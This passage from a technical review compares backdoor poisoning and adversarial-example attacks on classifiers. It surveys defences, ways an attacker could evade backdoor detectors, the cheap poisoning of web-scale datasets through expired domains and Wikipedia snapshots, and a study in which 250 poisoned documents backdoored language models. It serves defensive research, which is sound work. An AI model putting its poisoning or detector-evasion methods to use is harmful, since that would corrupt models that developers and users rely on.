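| Traffic signs | 55.35% | 1.29% | 89.15% | 87.99% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 58.21% | 1.83% | 41.69% | 41.72% |

These are averages over seven attacks. The highest success rate under A-ABL was 6.88%. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 47.15%, about the same as with adversarial training alone, so in this case A-ABL adds protection against backdoors without reducing protection against evasion. Its clean accuracy is still lower than that of methods that address only backdoors. Four such methods averaged between 88% and 91% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, although each failed badly against at least one attack.

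The division does not have to be exact, but it can discard a lot of good data. On unpoisoned traffic signs, the second stage kept only 49% of the images. An attacker who knew the method might also look for a trigger weak enough to pass the test at 2/255 but strong enough to survive training at 8/255.

Manoj and Blum's theory supports the general approach. They prove that, under their assumptions, removing enough poisoned examples for adversarial training to work is equivalent to learning a classifier that resists backdoors. If the poisoned share is small enough, a method that solves either problem can be adapted to solve the other.

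### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) presents Grond, a backdoor whose trigger is a type of adversarial perturbation, which adversarial training might be expected to suppress. In tests on CIFAR-10 with three architectures, adversarial training greatly increased robust accuracy but did not reduce the backdoor's success. Adversarial training can therefore fail to stop a backdoor even when its trigger is faint.

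Some backdoors have no small trigger. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2026), the attacker adds a whole category of unrelated natural pictures to the target class. The difference between a car and an unrelated picture is larger than any ordinary perturbation budget. Adversarial training still helped with inspection. In the paper's scenario, a consumer authority orders a model from a training company and compares it with fewer than 30 models of its own, some clean and some backdoored. The comparison was most reliable when the authority asked for adversarial training, and it often separated clean and backdoored models completely. Weng and colleagues likewise got better results with Neural Cleanse on robust networks.

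In *GARD*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) used 20,000 clean ImageNet images to repair already trained, backdoored versions of CLIP, the largest models in this group of studies. For each image, they computed a faint perturbation of the whole picture and a separate adversarial patch, both chosen to change the model's internal representation as much as possible. They then trained the model to represent both altered images like the original. They tested this against six backdoors on two image encoders, a vision transformer and a ResNet-50, and it reduced the attack success rate to below 1% in all 12 cases. The patches were essential against a backdoor with a patch trigger, and the whole-image perturbations were essential against one with a trigger spread across the image. Gao and colleagues had found much the same on small networks.

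GARD starts from a backdoored model and clean data, so it does not test whether adversarial training prevents a backdoor. Weng and colleagues compared matched ordinary and adversarial training using correctly labelled patches, but none of these newer studies repeats that comparison on a model of CLIP's size.

### What a defender can conclude

A defender cannot treat high robust accuracy as evidence that a network has no backdoor. Robust accuracy measures resistance only to perturbations within the tested budget, and even a trigger within that budget can still work on some images. If a network's true robust accuracy is 47%, such a trigger could succeed on as many as 53% of images. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* makes the related point that a network that withstands most, but not all, small perturbations can still have a backdoor with a small trigger.

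Anyone who must train on strangers' data and also needs protection against evasion should filter the data before adversarial training, and should include moved pixels or patches in that training if the loss of accuracy is acceptable. An unexpectedly high training error under PGD is a reason to inspect the data. A low error is reassuring only about triggers that the training perturbations can imitate, since a network can fit a correctly labelled patch without conflict. Trigger reconstruction is worth running on the finished network, where it may work better than on a network trained without adversarial examples.

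All of this assumes the defender runs the training. A dishonest seller of an "adversarially trained" model could add a large trigger without lowering the robust accuracy the customer measures.

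## Experiments that use evasion attacks to find backdoors

Neural Cleanse looks for a backdoor by running what amounts to a universal evasion attack on the suspect network. Ordinary PGD can also reveal a backdoor, because poisoning affects where the perturbed images end up and how many steps PGD needs to move them there.

The poisoned four-pixel classifier shows both effects. Its weights are (2, −1, 0.5, −3), and lighting the fourth pixel triggers class B. The clean class A image (0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0) has a score of 0.7, and PGD with steps of 0.05 moves it into class B in three steps. By then pixel 4 has brightened to 0.15, which accounts for 0.45 of the 0.975 fall in the score. The perturbation has partly rebuilt the trigger, even though the person running PGD knew nothing about it.

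With pixel 4 fully lit, the same image scores −2.3 and is classified as B. PGD now needs eight steps to change the label, and half of the rise in the score comes from darkening pixel 4. The image returns to its true class because the classifier has only two classes. In a network with ten or a hundred classes, PGD could move the image to any of the others, so only experiments can show which class it ends up in.

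### Clean images that drift to the target class

In *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024) ran an untargeted evasion attack on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. On a clean network, the wrong labels were spread almost evenly over the classes. A backdoored network with target class 0 assigned that label to more than 40% of the altered images. When the backdoor had a different target, the labels concentrated on that class instead. The pattern held for several kinds of trigger, for traffic signs and ten ImageNet classes, and for both PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack.

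They also compared the images' features, meaning the output of the last convolutional layer. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between an adversarial example and the triggered version of the same image was 0.75 to 0.97, depending on the backdoor. For adversarial examples made on a clean network, it was 1.60 to 2.64. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the last convolutional layer comes just before the final classification. Any two images that the network puts in the target class will tend to have similar features there, whether or not it put them in that class for the same reason.

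Niu and colleagues support the observation with a theorem about linear classifiers. It assumes that clean images leave some directions of the input space unused, as they leave pixel 4 dark, and it limits the perturbation budget. The part of the adversarial perturbation that lies along the trigger, as a share of the perturbation's length, is then at least

aA / √(a²A² + (A + c)²)

Here a is √2 − 1, and A is the number of poisoned images multiplied by the squared length of the trigger. The term c is smaller when the classifier separates the clean images by a wider margin. The paper concludes that the perturbation is very similar to the trigger, but the bound never exceeds about 0.38, no matter how large A is. It therefore guarantees some overlap with the trigger, but the perturbation could still point mostly in other directions.

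Because of this overlap, adversarial examples can help repair the network. Fine-tuning on clean images can't change weights that the trigger activates and clean images don't, but adversarial examples partly activate those weights. Niu and colleagues therefore compute adversarial examples on the backdoored network, give them their correct labels and fine-tune on them. A second round of fine-tuning on unaltered images restores clean accuracy. With a set of clean images 5% the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, the method cut the success rates of five backdoors from about 99% or more to between 0.46% and 1.39%. Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.64 percentage points. Ordinary fine-tuning left success rates of 4% to 13%.

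Their full method, Progressive Unified Defense, doesn't need clean data. It starts from a random tenth of the poisoned training set and repeats a cycle:

1. Fine-tune on adversarial examples, then on the unaltered images.
2. Average the weights of the networks from successive cycles.
3. Set aside images on which the repaired and original networks disagree, along with others that a statistical filter picks out.
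4. Train the network to unlearn the images it has set aside.

After this treatment, the backdoors succeeded on 0.31% to 1.44% of CIFAR-10 images. As the backdoor weakens, the first step turns into normal adversarial training, so the method should also protect against evasion. The paper reports a robust accuracy of 76.13% on CIFAR-10, compared with 77.49% for adversarial training alone. Both figures are above the RobustBench record for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, so they can't come from a test as hard as AutoAttack. The comparison may still hold, but the true robust accuracy is surely below 76%.

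### Triggered images that resist PGD

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense via Bridging Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, started from triggered images instead. They poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set with each of six backdoors and ran PGD on every training image, counting the steps until the predicted label changed. Poisoned images generally needed more steps than clean ones. Of the poisoned images whose predicted label changed, at least 40% went back to the true class.

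The paper's explanation is similar to that of the four-pixel example. A backdoored network is very confident about triggered images, so PGD has to alter them more before the label changes. By then, the alterations have switched off the neurons that respond to the trigger, leaving only the image's original content, such as a frog.

To find poisoned images, the defender trains a network on all the data, ranks the images by step count, and treats the top 20% as suspicious. The defender then replaces each suspicious image's label with the one PGD produced and trains again. If clean accuracy is too low, the suspicious group probably contains many clean images, so the defender shrinks it by two percentage points and repeats the process.

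| | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor success, no defence | 99.73% | 99.62% |
| Backdoor success, with the defence | 0.33% | 0.08% |
| Clean accuracy, no defence | 87.02% | 95.89% |
| Clean accuracy, with the defence | 85.31% | 95.79% |

Most of the defence's effect comes from the step count, which identified 98.35% of the poisoned images on average and wrongly flagged 1.35% of the clean ones. When Yin and colleagues gave the suspicious images random labels instead of the PGD labels, the backdoors succeeded only 1.26% of the time, and clean accuracy was 1.75 points lower. The tendency to return to the true class is therefore useful but not essential.

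The defence was weaker when only 1% of the images were poisoned, because fewer poisoned images affect the network less and make the two groups harder to separate. The suspicious group also always contains at least 2% of the data, so at that poisoning rate at least half of it must be clean. The researchers left out the random cropping and flipping that most training programs use, because it can interfere with backdoors, so their networks are less typical of what a defender would train.

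Zhao and Wressnegger's A-ABL defence, which also sets aside images whose labels are hard to change, missed nearly all images with a faint overlay, whereas Yin and colleagues caught 97.26% of theirs. The two methods measure how hard a label is to change in different ways, and the overlays may have differed in strength, so it's hard to say how well the step count works on faint triggers in general.

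### The backdoor direction in a vision transformer

Labels and step counts don't show whether PGD really uses the backdoor. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, looked for the answer inside the network. They took publicly available backdoored transformers and compared each image's internal activity with and without the trigger. The average difference at a given layer is

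r = average of (activity with the trigger − activity without it)

which is a single direction in the space of possible activity. To check that r causes the backdoor's behaviour, they added it to the activity of clean images, and 93.7% of them moved to the target class. Subtracting it from triggered images restored the correct label for 53.8%.

They then removed the direction from the weights. With r scaled to length 1, each weight matrix W that writes to the transformer's shared internal state becomes

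W − r rᵀ W

so that these matrices can no longer write anything along r. Over 33 models, this cut the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy went from 82.8% to 82.0%. The only attack that survived was the Blended overlay on CIFAR-100. Anyone who wants to compute r needs the trigger, however, so Karayalçin and colleagues present this as a way of studying backdoors and not as a defence.

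Using r, they could test whether adversarial examples activate the backdoor. They ran PGD at 8/255, with 5 steps from clean images and 15 from triggered ones. The table gives the approximate share of perturbed clean images that the model assigned to the target class, calculated from the paper's counts for models with 10% poisoning. The BPP backdoor's trigger slightly reduces the number of colours. SSBA hides a faint pattern that differs from image to image.

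| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 20% | 8% |
| TrojanNN patch | 18% | 0.7% |
| Blended overlay | 19% | 0.2% |
| SSBA | 16% | 0.1% |
| WaNet warp | 38% | 4% |
| BPP | 21% | 41% |
| Expected from an even spread | 11% | 1% |

On CIFAR-10, the target class of each of the six backdoors received more than an even share of the wrong labels, though less than the 40% in the earlier study. On CIFAR-100, the effect was strong only for BPP. The target classes for BadNets and WaNet also received more than an even share, but other classes unrelated to the backdoor received just as many images. A defender who assumed that the most common wrong label was the backdoor's target would often have identified the wrong class.

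Measurements of the network's internal activity partly explain this. Karayalçin and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between r and the change that PGD made to that activity. Cosine similarity is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. Among CIFAR-100 images that reached the target class, the similarity in the middle layers was about 0.8 for BPP and 0.7 for WaNet, but below 0.1 for BadNets. PGD with a small per-pixel budget can imitate a faint warp or a change of colours but not a bright patch, so it has to reach the target class in some other way.

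The results were more uniform when PGD started from triggered images. On CIFAR-100, roughly 20% to 50% of these images returned to their original class. In the later layers, PGD pushed the activity strongly against r for every kind of trigger, even for images that ended up in a third class. This supports Yin and colleagues' explanation that the extra steps go into undoing the backdoor.

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, another study from March 2026, is harder to reconcile with the 2024 results. Under untargeted PGD, the backdoor's target class was among the least common wrong labels, and it made up only 1.03% of them for a ResNet-18 with a WaNet backdoor. Niu and colleagues had used a similar network, the same dataset and the same type of trigger. One difference is that the 2026 networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet. Their WaNet backdoor was also weak, with a success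 rate of 60%, but the BadNets one worked 97% of the time and PGD didn't favour its target class either. Whatever the reason, a network can have a backdoor even if its adversarial labels are evenly spread.

### Detectors built for adversarial examples

A defender can also leave the backdoor in place and try to stop triggered images as they arrive. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models*, took four detectors designed for adversarial examples and tried them on triggered images:

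- Model mutation adds random noise to the weights of 100 copies of the network and counts how many copies change their answer.
- The activation-space method predicts a label from the activity at each layer and looks for images whose predicted label switches on the way through the network.
- Kernel density estimation measures how close an image's features are to those of ordinary images with the same predicted label.
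- Local intrinsic dimensionality compares the distances to an image's nearest neighbours, which follow a different pattern around malicious images.

Only model mutation needed a substantial change. Adversarial examples usually lie just across a decision boundary, so a little noise in the model's weights can change their labels. Triggered images are more stable than clean ones, so Jin and colleagues added a second stage with enough noise to change the labels of most clean images but not those of triggered images.

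Each cell in the table gives the score for adversarial examples, then the score for triggered images. The score is the probability that the detector ranks a random malicious image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Dataset and trigger | Model mutation | Activation space | Kernel density | Intrinsic dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
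| MNIST, square | 0.976 / 0.927 | 0.999 / 0.999 | 0.855 / 1.000 | 0.925 / 0.967 |
| Traffic signs, square | 0.939 / 0.818 | 0.850 / 0.963 | 0.795 / 0.993 | 0.907 / 0.993 |
| Faces, square | 0.925 / 0.965 | 0.945 / 0.949 | 0.808 / 0.996 | 0.829 / 0.877 |
| Faces, watermark | 0.849 / 0.808 | 0.945 / 0.957 | 0.780 / 0.709 | 0.851 / 0.759 |

The detectors did better on triggered images in 10 of the 16 comparisons and worse in 5. Jin and colleagues attribute the better results to the size of the change. A trigger has to work on every image, so it moves most of them far beyond the decision boundary, whereas an evasion attack can stop as soon as the label changes. They used Carlini and Wagner's evasion attack, which looks for the smallest change that works. This exaggerates the contrast, because PGD with its full budget would have moved images further past the boundary. The watermark trigger, which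 is spread over the whole face, was an exception and was harder to detect for three of the four methods.

The same stability defeats another group of defences. Some blur an image or reduce its colours and check whether the network's confidence changes, and others add noise to several copies and take the majority label. Both work on adversarial examples because the perturbation is fragile, but a backdoor trigger survives these changes, so the network still gives the target label.

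The model mutation detector took 230 to 437 milliseconds per image, while classification took less than 8. The kernel density estimation detector took about 3 milliseconds on the small networks and 40 on the face network.

### Attackers who know the test

None of the experiments on step counts, adversarial fine-tuning or borrowed detectors included an attacker who had prepared for these methods. Earlier work suggests what such an attacker would probably try.

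An attacker who can only poison data could add images that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels, the "laundry" method that Mo and colleagues describe. The network would then be less confident about triggered images, and PGD would need fewer steps to change their labels. Model mutation flags images that are either unusually sensitive or unusually stable, so an attacker who tunes the trigger to make triggered images about as stable as clean ones would pass both stages. The two methods that measure distances between features are vulnerable to latent backdoors, which give triggered images the same internal representation as real members of the target class.

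A dishonest trainer can also scale up the network's outputs until the gradient that PGD needs vanishes. An inspector running PGD would then see no tendency for inputs to move towards any class and would get no useful step counts. Croce and Hein's loss function avoids this problem, but it would not help against the signature-based backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues.

Karayalçin and colleagues also propose a scan that needs no images and looks for early-layer weights that point unusually strongly at one class. It easily found the WaNet and BPP backdoors but failed on patches, and they concede that an attacker who controls training could bypass it fairly easily.

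### Triggers the attacker never chose

A backdoored network may respond to patterns that its attacker never used. *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020) describes how to make such a pattern without knowing the original trigger. The method applies a form of randomised smoothing to the poisoned classifier to make it more robust, then computes adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier, allowing large perturbations. These examples contain conspicuous patches of colour. A person cuts out a patch or copies its colours with basic image-editing tools and pastes the result onto other images. Patterns made from a handful of images fooled the original, unsmoothed classifier on much of the test set. The same procedure did not break clean classifiers.

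An ordinary backdoor therefore doesn't give the attacker who planted it exclusive control, since an outsider with a copy of the network can make a trigger that works. This exposes the victim to more than one possible attacker, but it also helps the inspector, who only has to find any trigger that works, not the original one.

The 2026 study asks whether such patterns outlive a repair. Its attack resembles targeted PGD but also rewards perturbations that shift the network's features in the direction of the original trigger:

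J(x) = −L(F_θ(x), t) + β⟨φ(x), d⟩

Here t is the target class, φ(x) the features, d the direction in which the trigger moves them, and β the weight of that second goal. The researchers applied the method to CIFAR-10 networks that two published defences had repaired.

| Defence | Success of the original trigger after repair | Success of the new attack after repair |
|---|---|---|
| BAN (fine-tuning against noise in the neurons) | 8.6% to 21.1% | 74.2% to 87.5% |
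| NAD | 7.9% to 10.4% | 63.4% to 85.0% |

The paper concludes that the repairs disabled the trigger but left the backdoor in place. The results don't establish this, because the paper has no matching test on networks that never had a backdoor. Targeted PGD can reach a chosen class on most undefended networks, so a success rate of 80% might be ordinary evasion. The attack also computes a new perturbation for each image, so it doesn't produce a reusable trigger. The result does show that a low success rate for the original trigger is weak evidence of how the repaired network will respond to other inputs.

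Niu and colleagues repaired backdoored networks by fine-tuning them on adversarial examples, after which the original trigger almost stopped working. The 2026 study fine-tuned CIFAR-10 networks on its own perturbations and then searched for new ones, which still succeeded more than 95% of the time for three of the four backdoors. Both results can be correct, because Niu and colleagues tested a fixed pattern, while the 2026 study tested an attacker who keeps searching.

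### Backdoors that nobody planted

Networks can have weaknesses that look just like backdoors even when nobody planted them. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, examined 56 published image and text models that others had trained on clean data. They found 315 "natural backdoors", with at least one in every model. Scanners designed for planted backdoors found at most 65.

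For example, one patch for VGG-16, a widely used ImageNet network, covers 0.9% of the picture, or roughly 22 by 22 pixels. It made the network assign 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images to a single class. The planted patch that the researchers show for comparison covers 4.6% of the picture.

Their search generalises the one in Neural Cleanse. It looks for a transformation g that minimises

L(F_θ(g(x)), t) + λk · (D(g(x), x) / β)^b

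where D measures how much g changes the image and β is the largest change allowed. The exponent b is greater than 1, so the penalty climbs steeply as the change approaches the limit. The transformation can be a patch whose shape and position depend on the image, or a change to the whole picture, such as a warp or a colour filter. D can measure the number of altered pixels, the size of the change or a difference in visual style.

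Natural backdoors closely resemble universal perturbations and differ mainly in what their definitions allow. A universal perturbation must be nearly invisible but may cause any error, whereas a natural backdoor has a fixed target class but may be visible as long as people still recognise the picture. Tao and colleagues also count transformations that turn only one particular class into another, such as cats into birds. With a narrower definition or a smaller β, their total would be lower than 315.

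They trace these weaknesses mainly to the make-up of the training data, and to a lesser extent to the architecture and training procedure. Retraining the models on the patterns they had found removed the weaknesses they studied and reduced accuracy by less than 2%.

A thorough search finds trigger patterns in clean networks too. The 2020 work on alternative triggers treated resistance to such patterns as the mark of a clean network, but its patterns came from a few images and some manual editing. Reconstructing a small, effective trigger therefore proves that a network has an exploitable weakness, but not that anyone put it there. The difference may not matter to a customer deciding whether to use the model, but one who wants to accuse the supplier needs more evidence, such as the poisoned images or a comparison with honestly trained models of the same kind.

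## Evidence from practice on which attack is more likely

Laboratory success rates are measured by assuming that the attacker already has access to the training data, the weights or the classifier's answers. A backdoor that works on 99% of triggered images is harmless if nobody can plant it, and PGD is no use to someone who can't get an altered image to the classifier. To judge which attack is more likely, a defender also needs to know how often attackers have that access and what they have done with it.

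### Buying a share of a public dataset

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and anyone who wants the pictures has to download them from the original sites. When a site's domain name expires, anybody can buy it and serve a different picture at the old address. The buyer cannot change the caption, because it comes from the list.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated the cost of poisoning ten datasets by buying expired domains that had hosted their images. For less than $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in any one of them, or about 40,000 of the 408 million images listed in LAION-400M. Older datasets were more exposed. Expired domains hosted 6.48% of the images in PubFig, a 2010 collection of faces, compared with 0.71% for LAION-400M, from 2021. Even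 on the day COYO-700M was released, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of its images, because its makers had spent nearly a year collecting addresses and some had already lapsed.

Buying expired domains helps an attacker only if people still download the images listed at those domains. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests. They counted a download only when one IP address requested at least 90% of the images they controlled in that dataset, and when those images made up at least half of its requests to their domains. By this strict count, an attacker could have poisoned more than 800 downloads. The researchers answered every request with an error message instead of an image.

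They also tested whether so few images could affect a model. On a private copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model that matches pictures with text. The model gave a chosen picture the attacker's label in 60% of the trials. In a second test, they tried to make an image filter reject a chosen picture as unsafe, and succeeded more than 90% of the time. The experiment shows that poisoned pictures can get into a training set and affect the model, but it does not measure a backdoor's success rate, because neither attack used a trigger.

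Text datasets have a similar weakness. Developers train on snapshots of Wikipedia, which the site makes twice a month in a predictable order. Someone who edits an article just before it is copied can get the edit into the snapshot, even though volunteers often remove vandalism within minutes. Carlini and colleagues estimate that this could affect 6.5% of English articles and between 0.95% and 25.3% in other languages, but they expect bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

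For image datasets, they propose publishing a cryptographic hash of every picture, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. Six of the ten datasets adopted this, but the check also discards a lot of good data. Of 3.3 million pictures in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Innocent changes such as resizing probably explain most of the mismatches. Three large datasets released in 2023, after the first version of the paper, had no such hashes.

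### How many poisoned examples an attacker needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether language models trained on more data are harder to backdoor, since the same number of poisoned examples makes up a smaller share of a bigger dataset. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and in the main comparison they increased the amount of training text in proportion to model size. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

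The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the largest models, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. Those models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

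Manoj and Blum had proved a similar result for simpler classifiers. If this result holds widely, the poisoning rate is a poor measure of how hard an attack is. A larger dataset draws on more sources, so an attacker has more places to insert the same 250 documents.

The number applies to one crude behaviour in language models, and an image classifier could need more or fewer. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a related backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They did not test whether a backdoor planted this early survives the safety training that companies do before release, so they do not claim to have demonstrated a complete attack.

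Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* that public benchmarks may give attackers another way to plant backdoors, because developers have a reason to train on any data that raises their scores.

### Access inside companies

Many companies train on data that no outsider can buy or edit. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who work with AI in industry who could access their data and models. Outsiders generally either had no access or could query a model and see its outputs. The assumptions behind backdoor and evasion attacks both held in some companies. However, the survey found that papers on backdoors assume the attacker can alter an unrealistically large share of the training data, and that papers on black-box evasion assume unrealistically many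 queries.

This criticism applies well to the original BadNets experiments, which poisoned 10% of the training set. It applies much less to an attack that needs 250 documents, or to recent black-box attacks that need fewer than 1,000 queries. Grosse and colleagues accept that low-budget attacks exist and that companies should prepare for them. They concentrated on public access and warn that the real exposure may be larger.

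### How attackers get past deployed filters

Evasion attackers only have to send an input, and spam, malware and phishing filters receive hostile inputs all the time. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue that these attackers seldom use anything like FGSM or PGD. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and found no incidents involving adversarial examples or gradients.

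The researchers then asked a security company for data from its deep-learning phishing detector. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for 9,000 phishing pages, which human experts had to sort. The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the training set. The researchers looked closely at a small number of the others and found tricks that phishers have used for decades.

This sample could easily miss the attack that Apruzzese and colleagues were looking for. A page optimised with PGD, using the full budget, might have moved so far past the decision boundary that the detector classified it as harmless with high confidence, in which case it would never have reached the experts. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they cannot prove their claim, and they call for forensic methods that could identify an adversarial example after the fact.

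Their study of a 2021 contest helps explain why a criminal might not use gradients. Teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they could only query, using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than an attack algorithm. Research papers usually measure an attacker's effort in queries, but for someone running a business, a day's work may matter more than 288 extra queries.

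Deployed systems also hide the classifier. Facebook's spam filter has four layers, and the first ones exist to stop mass attacks, including attempts to learn from repeated queries. Few messages reach the final, deep-learning layer. The sender does not get an immediate answer and may not know that a classifier was involved. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) similarly argues that outsiders normally cannot see the gradients or answers of network intrusion detectors.

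An attacker without gradients can still search for adversarial examples. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes a version of its attack in which the attacker tries random changes to a file and keeps the best one. Hiding or distorting the gradients would not stop this attacker, as with Square Attack on images.

The largest set of real phishing pages comes from Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*. They ran 451,514 pages from 2021 to 2023 through detectors that compare a page's appearance with known brands, then examined 1,000 failures by hand for each of six detectors. The table shows the results for the four that rely on logos.

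| Detector | Logo looked like the genuine one | Visible difference | Of these, outdated logo | Of these, no logo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhishIntention | 44.5% | 55.5% | 15.4% | 4.4% |
| Phishpedia | 26.4% | 73.6% | 19.4% | 8.8% |
| PhishZoo | 64.9% | 35.1% | 0.8% | 3.7% |
| Involution | 24.0% | 76.0% | 10.2% | 4.8% |

All four columns show shares of the 1,000 failures. Other visible differences included new colours, added text and pop-up windows. Many of the failures may not have been deliberate evasion. A phisher who uses an old logo has probably just copied an old page. Adding current logos to Phishpedia's reference list raised its detection rate from 74.46% to 87.97%.

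Ji and colleagues suspect adversarial manipulation in some of the pages whose logos looked genuine. Of 206 such logos that Phishpedia missed, 190 had similarity scores between 0.6 and the detector's threshold of 0.83. This is weak evidence of manipulation, because any page that a detector misses on similarity has a score below the threshold, whatever the cause. One altered Facebook logo is more suggestive, because the changes were in areas that could affect the detector but that people would hardly notice.

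Evidence about cameras is thinner. Most published sign attacks failed on the commercial cars that Wang, Xie and colleagues tested, but this was an experiment, not a record of real attacks. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews cases from ATLAS, a public list of attacks on AI systems that the US non-profit MITRE presents as real-world examples. In some cases, academics had attacked realistic or live systems without malice, and the review found no clear motive for anyone to do the same maliciously. In others, the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wants.

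### What practitioners fear and what they have seen

In 2020, practitioners worried much more about poisoning than about evasion. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations for Microsoft and asked each which attack would affect it most (*Adversarial Machine Learning*, 2020).

| Attack | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 |
| Stealing the model | 6 |
| Reconstructing private training data (model inversion) | 4 |
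| Backdoored model | 4 |
| Finding out whose data the model was trained on (membership inference) | 3 |
| Adversarial examples | 2 |
| Adversarial examples in the physical world | 0 |

The published counts add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations. The researchers suggest that the fear of poisoning may come from the fame of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users taught it to post abuse. They also think physical attacks came last because none of the organisations seemed to make things like cars or drones.

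Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*. They asked about the most pressing security problems before naming any attack. Seven answers were about poisoning, three were about evasion, and 35 were about ordinary computer security, such as access control. Asked how likely an attack on their AI systems was in the next 12 months, 17.2% said likely or very likely, and about half said unlikely or very unlikely.

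The survey also asked what had already happened. Of the 139 practitioners, 24 said that someone or something had got around one of their AI systems, but only five described an attack on machine learning:

- Job applicants had sent spam to work out how to get past an automated system (evasion).
- Two respondents reported image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles that led to dangerous path planning. They doubted that anybody had caused the errors on purpose.
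- One reported that somebody had retrained systems to give false outputs, without further detail (poisoning).
- One reported that a partner company's employees, who were labelling training data and feared losing their jobs to automation, had stalled or sabotaged the work (poisoning).

Three of the five cases are evasion and two are poisoning. Without the doubtful vehicle errors, only one evasion case remains. These are too few cases to show which attack is more likely. None of the five descriptions mentions a trigger, so the poisoning cases are not known to be backdoors. The labellers are still a useful example, because they already had the access that dirty-label poisoning requires.

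Another respondent described a case that looked like poisoning but was an accident. Because of a badly configured filter, one family of malware was so common in the training data that the new model was worse than the old one.

Respondents who thought an attack irrelevant usually said that attackers lacked the necessary access. The most common reason for dismissing poisoning was that outsiders could not reach the training data (14 answers), and for evasion it was that attackers could not reach the inputs (11 answers). Some of those who dismissed evasion seem to have confused it with poisoning, since five answers about evasion discussed training data.

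### What NIST recommends

The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues), does not rank backdoor and adversarial-example attacks by priority. It lists evasion, black-box evasion, backdoor poisoning and clean-label backdoors as separate entries under integrity violations, the attacks that make a system produce wrong outputs. Tampering with a model also has its own entry under supply-chain attacks, so the risk to a company that downloads a model is classified separately from the risk to one that collects its own data.

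The taxonomy describes ways to limit each kind of attack and notes the weaknesses of those methods, but following it is voluntary. It measures risk by how far a possible event threatens an organisation and how severe the outcome would be. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends too much on the application. An organisation that wants to rank the attacks therefore has to estimate the likelihood and harm of each one itself.

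Some of the examples in the introduction, such as stop signs that classifiers mistook for speed limits and people in glasses whom a system misidentified, call for caution as evidence of how likely an attack is. The stop-sign example, at least, resembles experiments like the one by Eykholt and colleagues, which show that such attacks are possible but don't measure how often they happen. In June 2025 NIST announced an error on the first page of the index, which it plans to correct in a later revision, so entry numbers are worth checking against any update before quoting them.

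### Expected loss in two invented deployments

A defender can combine access, success and harm in one estimate for a year:

expected loss = probability of access × success rate given access × attacked inputs × harm per success

Suppose an online marketplace trains a classifier on photographs taken by its own staff and uses it to block banned goods. Anyone can upload a picture. Now suppose a factory downloads a trained classifier from a public site and uses it unchanged to spot damaged packaging. All the images this classifier receives come from cameras inside the plant, and outsiders cannot alter them.

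An attacker who tampered with the factory's model cannot enter the plant either, but a well-chosen trigger might appear there anyway. Suppose the trigger is a yellow "special offer" label. If there is a 1% chance that the model has this backdoor and a 50% chance that such labels appear on the production line, the probability of access is 0.5%.

| All figures invented | Access | Success given access | Attacked inputs | Harm per success | Expected loss |
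|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace, evasion | 90% | 20% | 5,000 | $5 | $4,500 |
| Marketplace, backdoor | 0.1% | 90% | 20,000 | $5 | $90 |
| Factory, evasion | 0.1% | 50% | 1,000 | $20 | $10 |
| Factory, backdoor | 0.5% | 90% | 10,000 | $20 | $900 |

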